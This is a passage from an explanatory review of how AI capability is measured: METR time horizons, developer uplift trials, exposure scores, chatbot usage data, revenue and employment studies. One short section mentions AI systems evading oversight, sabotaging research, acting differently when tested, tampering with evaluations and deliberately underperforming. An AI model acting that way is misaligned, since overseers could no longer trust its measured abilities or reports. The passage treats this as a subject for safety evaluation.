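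Forecasts from the chart have been both too fast and too slow. In August 2025 a commenter on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025) noted that AI 2027's fast curve showed an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of that year, when GPT-5 had just reached 25 minutes. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 reached half that within weeks, and she called her forecast much too conservative. In November Naam wrote in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the AI Futures Project's leaders were still forecasting a singularity fairly soon.

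### Developers on their own projects

METR also ran a randomized trial in 2025 on whether AI speeds up experienced programmers. It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for about five years on average. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterward believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%).

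The trial measured uplift, the change in people's speed when they work with AI, while a time horizon measures what a model can do alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could therefore have a horizon of about an hour and still slow people down. The developers in the trial knew their code well, unlike METR's paid newcomers, and their projects had high standards that automatic tests don't capture. As with GDPval, checking and fixing a model's work can take an expert more time than the model saves. However, the trial covered only 16 developers using early-2025 tools, and others might have worked faster with AI. Its most durable finding may be the gap of about 40 percentage points between the developers' perceived and measured changes in speed.

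METR repeated the experiment with later models. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both intervals included zero. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) said the true speedup was probably larger. Some developers had refused to take part or kept certain tasks out of the study because they expected AI to help and did not want to risk having to work without it.

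If AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten equally long tasks and does nothing for the rest, it saves 25% of the total time. But if the developer withholds those five tasks from the trial, the trial will find no saving. Developers had also begun running several agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measured how much work they were getting done. METR now considers this trial design unreliable and is looking at alternatives, including automated analysis of agents' transcripts.

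### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Company records avoid some of these problems because they cover work that employees would have done anyway. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that agents completed only 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs trained models.

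Naam argued from these data, and from similar figures published by Google, that extrapolated horizons greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style horizons, then compared them with the companies' figures for the same models. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. AI 2027's curve was more than 110 times too high for both companies. The best models of September had a converted horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times as long as OpenAI's, which implies that OpenAI's 80% horizon was only about 12 minutes.

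Part of this gap may come from whose working time is used to measure task length. In its 2025 paper, METR gave a few issues from its own software to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect how long its own researchers would need, an hour on its scale could equal 5 to 18 hours on METR's.

The 80% threshold also widens the gap. Success rates of 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at around 3 hours would put the 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks at a little over 2 hours, about 11 times the 80% horizon. For GPT-5 on METR's tasks, that ratio was about 5.5. Success falls more gradually with length on OpenAI's tasks, probably because real tasks of the same length differ more in difficulty. This more gradual decline alone could account for a factor of two. Together with the difference in how human time is measured, it could explain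 most of a 33-fold gap, although the contractor comparison is too small to establish this.

The remaining gap may reflect a real weakness of agents on messy work, or a difference in which tasks people give them. Naam lists the objection that some tasks may have been impossible, along with doubts about using the Epoch index at all. Employees may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate.

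OpenAI's data support Naam's view that horizons on real work are much shorter than METR's, but they don't clearly show slower progress. Naam found that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. But if the success rate falls with task length as it did in the invented example, going from 23% to 46% on tasks of the same length takes about 1.75 doublings of the horizon. Over the seven months from March to October, that is one doubling every 4 months, close to METR's 3.6.

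### Horizons and the risk from autonomous AI

METR developed these measurements partly to judge whether AI systems could escape human control. A short horizon is reassuring because evading oversight or sabotaging a company's research would probably take many steps without help. A long horizon removes that reassurance, but it doesn't show that a model would try to do either. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes plans to combine capability tests with evidence of real-world effects and information from AI companies.

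METR has since had to rely more on the companies. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up AI development, which could leave people less time to notice and correct problems. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarized METR's central estimate as progress at about twice the earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and noted that this was several months ahead of AI 2027's schedule. The published argument relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index instead of time horizons. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

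Capable models may also behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. METR has begun to study whether models can tamper with evaluations or deliberately underperform. If they can, even a short measured time horizon would no longer be reassuring.

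## Usage, revenue and employment as evidence of capability

Economic data record ordinary use, so they mostly avoid the problem of models behaving differently when tested. But capability is only one of the things that affect them. A model may be able to do a task that nobody gives it, people may use it without paying, and a company may pay for it without changing how many people it employs. The further a measure is from the model, the more it also depends on prices, habits, regulation and the state of the economy.

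### Estimating what AI could do

Exposure scores estimate how much of a job AI could speed up. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) produced the most influential ones by having people and GPT-4 rate 19,265 task descriptions from O\*NET. A task is exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. Exposure is direct if a language model alone could do this, and indirect if someone would first have to build more software around the model. By this measure, about 80% of US workers had at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half.

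Each score is a judgment about a short task description, and no model attempted the tasks. The scores also leave out whether using AI would be legal, affordable or welcome. Eloundou and colleagues warned that technical feasibility does not guarantee automation.

The scores also depend heavily on how much credit indirect exposure gets. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, calculate an occupation's exposure as

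D + δ × I,

where D is the share of working time spent on directly exposed tasks, I is the share spent on indirectly exposed ones, and δ is the credit for indirect exposure, usually ½. Suppose a job is 30% direct, 50% indirect and 20% unexposed. Its score is 0.55 with the usual weight, but 0.30 if only direct exposure counts. With the 2023 ratings, the number of US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 is 5.5 million when δ is 0, 36.2 million when it is ½ and 74.1 million when it is 1. No data can settle which of these is right, because the choice is about how much credit to give software that does not exist yet.

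Researchers were still using the 2023 ratings in 2026, although fixed ratings can't reflect later progress. Rating the tasks again doesn't fully solve this. When Mouchel and colleagues had seven newer models apply an updated rubric, the rating for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, while the rating for market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89. The version they adjusted to match Claude usage put 30.1 million workers above 0.5, fewer than the 2023 ratings had, even though AI had improved greatly since then. Because the raters and the rubric had also changed, the difference doesn't measure AI progress.

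The 2023 ratings also predict actual use poorly. Among tasks that those ratings counted as exposed, Mouchel and colleagues compared the ones with recorded Claude use to the ones without. The 2023 ratings ranked a used task above an unused one about 54% of the time, counting ties as half, which is barely better than chance. The new ratings did so 64% to 67% of the time. Low use doesn't prove that a score is wrong, because privacy rules and proprietary software can keep people from using a capable model. These were the main obstacles in Wan and colleagues' simulation.

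### What people ask chatbots to do

Usage data show which tasks people bring to AI, but only after millions of private conversations have been sorted. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify each message by topic and by whether it concerned work, with up to ten earlier messages as context. The model had no information about the user's occupation, and no researcher read the messages.

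The classifier also separated requests for information or advice ("asking") from requests for a finished output ("doing"). OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* put asking at 49% of messages, doing at 40%, and personal expression at 11%. People also seek advice at work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) sorts consumers' requests into 165 work activities, and Rijo (2026), in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*, reported that decision-making accounted for 21.6% of US work requests. GDPval tests only deliverables, so it barely covers what may be the most common use of chatbots.

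Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that the share of consumer requests related to work fell from 51.6% in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026. In the first year of this decline, work's share fell because other messages grew eightfold while work messages more than tripled, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that AI is disappointing people at work. The data also exclude business accounts on the Enterprise plan and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so a programmer who moves from ChatGPT to Codex drops out of the figures just as they start to hand over harder work.

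Codex data point the other way. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) that Codex's active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who made at least one request for a task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. This is the closest measure in usage data to METR's time horizons, but it counts users by what they asked for, even if they threw away the result.

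Anthropic's Economic Index uses a similar method for Claude. For its January edition, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer a fixed set of questions about anonymized transcripts, such as how complex the task was and whether Claude succeeded. The index also matches conversations to O\*NET tasks and separates automation, in which the user hands over a task with little further input, from augmentation, in which the user and Claude work on it together.

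In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) found that the product people use strongly affects how much they delegate. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, took one prompt. Users still gave Claude more autonomy in Claude Code when the same model family ran both products. A rise in automation can therefore come from people switching products, without any improvement in the model.

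The index also has a less obvious flaw. When it measures how much of an occupation's work people already do with Claude, it counts a task only if the 2023 ratings had called it exposed. Mouchel and colleagues point out that even heavy use of Claude for a task that GPT-4 had rated as not exposed would count as zero. The measure therefore misses the most interesting kind of progress, where AI turns out to do something the raters thought it couldn't.

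OpenAI and Anthropic also have data only on their own customers, and they decide what to publish. About 30% of respondents to Anthropic's user survey worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women. In the same survey, 86% said AI had made them faster, but programmers in METR's trial said the same even though AI had slowed them down.

Even an accurate count of tasks can mislead about who is using AI for what. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* excluded generic work such as writing emails and found that 43.5% of the remaining work messages concerned tasks from outside the user's own occupation. A shop owner who asks ChatGPT about a lease may otherwise have guessed, and probably wouldn't have consulted a lawyer with 14 years' experience. A model can be useful to such a person long before it wins comparisons on GDPval, which helps explain why usage can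 be higher than scores suggest in some places and much lower in others.

### Do GDPval gains predict usage?

In December, Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar tested this link directly in OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), which studied ChatGPT's business customers around three model releases. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that between April 20 and November 22, weekly requests to the most advanced models grew 3.5-fold per active user, while all requests grew 1.4-fold. Users were therefore moving to stronger models as well as using AI more.

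The researchers then compared 19 kinds of department, such as engineering and sales. The share of requests going to advanced models tended to grow faster in departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on relevant GDPval tasks, with a correlation of 0.34.

The correlation of 0.34 is weak, since differences in GDPval gains account for only about 12% of the variation in usage growth. With 19 departments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so chance alone could plausibly have produced it. Technical departments might also have adopted new models quickly regardless of their GDPval gains, because their staff follow releases closely and already have the software to run agents.

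The study also does not test whether a general benchmark, or simply how technical a department is, would predict usage growth equally well, which is the comparison that would bear most on GDPval's value. The study is sensibly designed to test predictive validity, and repeating it over several releases with rival benchmarks would be very valuable. For now, it provides slight evidence that GDPval predicts which customers will use a new model more, and little evidence on whether GDPval does this better than an exam would.

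### What paying customers know

Payment is in some ways a stricter test than usage. A company that renews a contract has usually seen the model's mistakes and paid people to fix them, a cost that GDPval win rates don't include. It can also compare products on its own work, with its own files and software. Sustained revenue is much harder to game than grading, because a developer can tune a model to please graders but would struggle to keep thousands of customers paying for a product that doesn't help them.

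OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's annualized revenue had risen from $2 billion in 2023 to over $20 billion in 2025. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found that companies producing AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the US software industry's output. Growth on that scale would be hard to explain if the products were useless.

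But revenue is price times quantity, and neither follows capability closely. If a developer halves its price and customers buy 50% more, its revenue falls by a quarter, even if the model is better than before. A model that people can download for free may be highly capable and earn its developer nothing. Revenue also depends on supply. Friar's figures show OpenAI's computing capacity growing almost as fast as its revenue, so part of the revenue growth may reflect how quickly the company could install chips.

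Revenue can also overstate capability. Investors' money lets a developer sell access below cost to win customers, who might not stay at full price. Companies also buy AI because they expect it to improve, or because their competitors have it and a salesperson persuaded them. A first contract is therefore fairly weak evidence of capability. Renewals at a price that covers costs would be much stronger evidence, but developers rarely publish renewal data that outsiders can check.

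Adoption figures are less impressive than sales. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, rising to over 60% in computing and publishing, according to Census Bureau survey data reported by *Fortune* in December 2026. These figures count occasional users the same as businesses that have rebuilt their operations around AI. Carollo and colleagues found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, only 37% of companies reported any effect from AI on operating profit, and that share had not grown.

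McKinsey's flat 37% is good evidence that the benefits of AI have not spread to most companies, but poor evidence of how large they are where they exist. The question has a threshold, so a company whose gain grew from 1% of profit to 10% would count once in both years, and the figure could stay flat while the total benefit rose. The figure also relies on managers being able to tell what caused a change in profit. These limits weaken it as evidence against the idea that better models quickly create value.

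The need to reorganize work probably explains part of the delay. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said the most valuable uses often required changing roles and workplaces. Anthropic has the same difficulty. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) calculated that even non-technical employees would need half their week to read everything their agents produce. Checking output is the bottleneck there, as it is in GDPval's time estimates.

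### Three studies of jobs

Employment is the furthest of these measures from the model. Three prominent studies from 2025 seem to disagree about it.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records covering millions of US workers to compare how employment changed in jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same firm. They based their measure of exposure partly on the 2023 ratings. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations had no such decline.

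The Yale Budget Lab instead measured how fast the mix of occupations was changing in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*. Its index adds up the changes in every occupation's share of employment, counting gains and losses alike, and halves the total. If clerks fell from 10% of workers to 8%, nurses rose from 5% to 7%, and no other shares changed, the index would be 2 points. The mix was changing only slightly faster than when the internet spread, and the shift had begun before ChatGPT came out.

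Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who had adopted chatbots fared about the same as those who had not. The estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1%.

| | Data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
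| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US payroll records | Young workers in more and less exposed jobs at the same firm | 13% relative fall in employment |
| Yale Budget Lab | US household survey | Change in the occupational mix now and in earlier periods | Slightly faster, starting before ChatGPT |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish surveys and official records | Workers who did and did not adopt chatbots | No detectable effect on pay or hours |

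All three findings can be true. Suppose young workers in the most exposed jobs make up 1% of all employment. If 13% of those jobs disappear, Yale's index moves by roughly 0.13 points, too little to distinguish from ordinary changes. If firms hire older people into the same occupations instead, the index doesn't move at all. The Danish study mainly follows people who already have jobs, so it could easily miss graduates whom nobody hired. Its surveys also date from 2023 and 2024, before capable agents were common, and Danish employers and unions may respond to new technology differently from American ones.

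The fall in employment among young workers could still have causes other than AI. Comparing jobs within a firm controls for anything that affects the whole firm equally, such as higher borrowing costs, but not for cost-cutting that falls hardest on junior programmers. Errors in the exposure ratings add to the uncertainty, though random errors would usually make a real effect look smaller.

Evidence from 2026 fits the same pattern of weak hiring without mass layoffs. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June, judged the effects on US jobs to be small and somewhat mixed. The companies that Anthropic interviewed described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and Anthropic itself has been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff. The interviewed companies chose to use Claude, so they may be early examples of a wider change or just unusual.

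The largest estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer US white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, Axios reported in November. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The two groups attributed the gap to people never being hired and named AI as a possible cause.

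This matches the payroll study on where the gap appears, but the size of the gap depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. Companies hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates then rose sharply, so white-collar hiring would probably have slowed anyway. The shortfall also begins in April 2023, a month after GPT-4's release, when very few companies had AI doing any of their work. AI can't plausibly explain that early shortfall, though it might explain a good deal of what came later.

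### Whether steady employment means weak AI

The absence of large job losses is decent evidence that AI cannot yet do most office jobs cheaply, with no reorganization and little checking. If it could, employers would have strong reasons to cut staff, and the losses should be visible by now.

Stable employment is much weaker evidence against more modest claims about capability. If AI lets a firm produce the same output with 20% less labor, and lower prices raise demand for that output by 25%, employment doesn't change (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). A capable model also has no effect on jobs at a company that doesn't use it, or in a profession where the law requires a human signature. OpenAI's argument that adoption lags capability could be true, but without a time limit, no null result could count against it. The argument would be testable if it came with a prediction of how much output or hiring should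 change, and by when, in a sector with few obstacles to adoption, such as software.

Job losses would need the same caution, because a company can freeze hiring because it expects AI to improve, or blame AI for cuts it wanted to make anyway. Output per worker would be a more direct sign of what AI adds. Carollo and colleagues found that AI's effect on US productivity growth also appears small so far, and they traced the recent pickup in productivity mainly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI.
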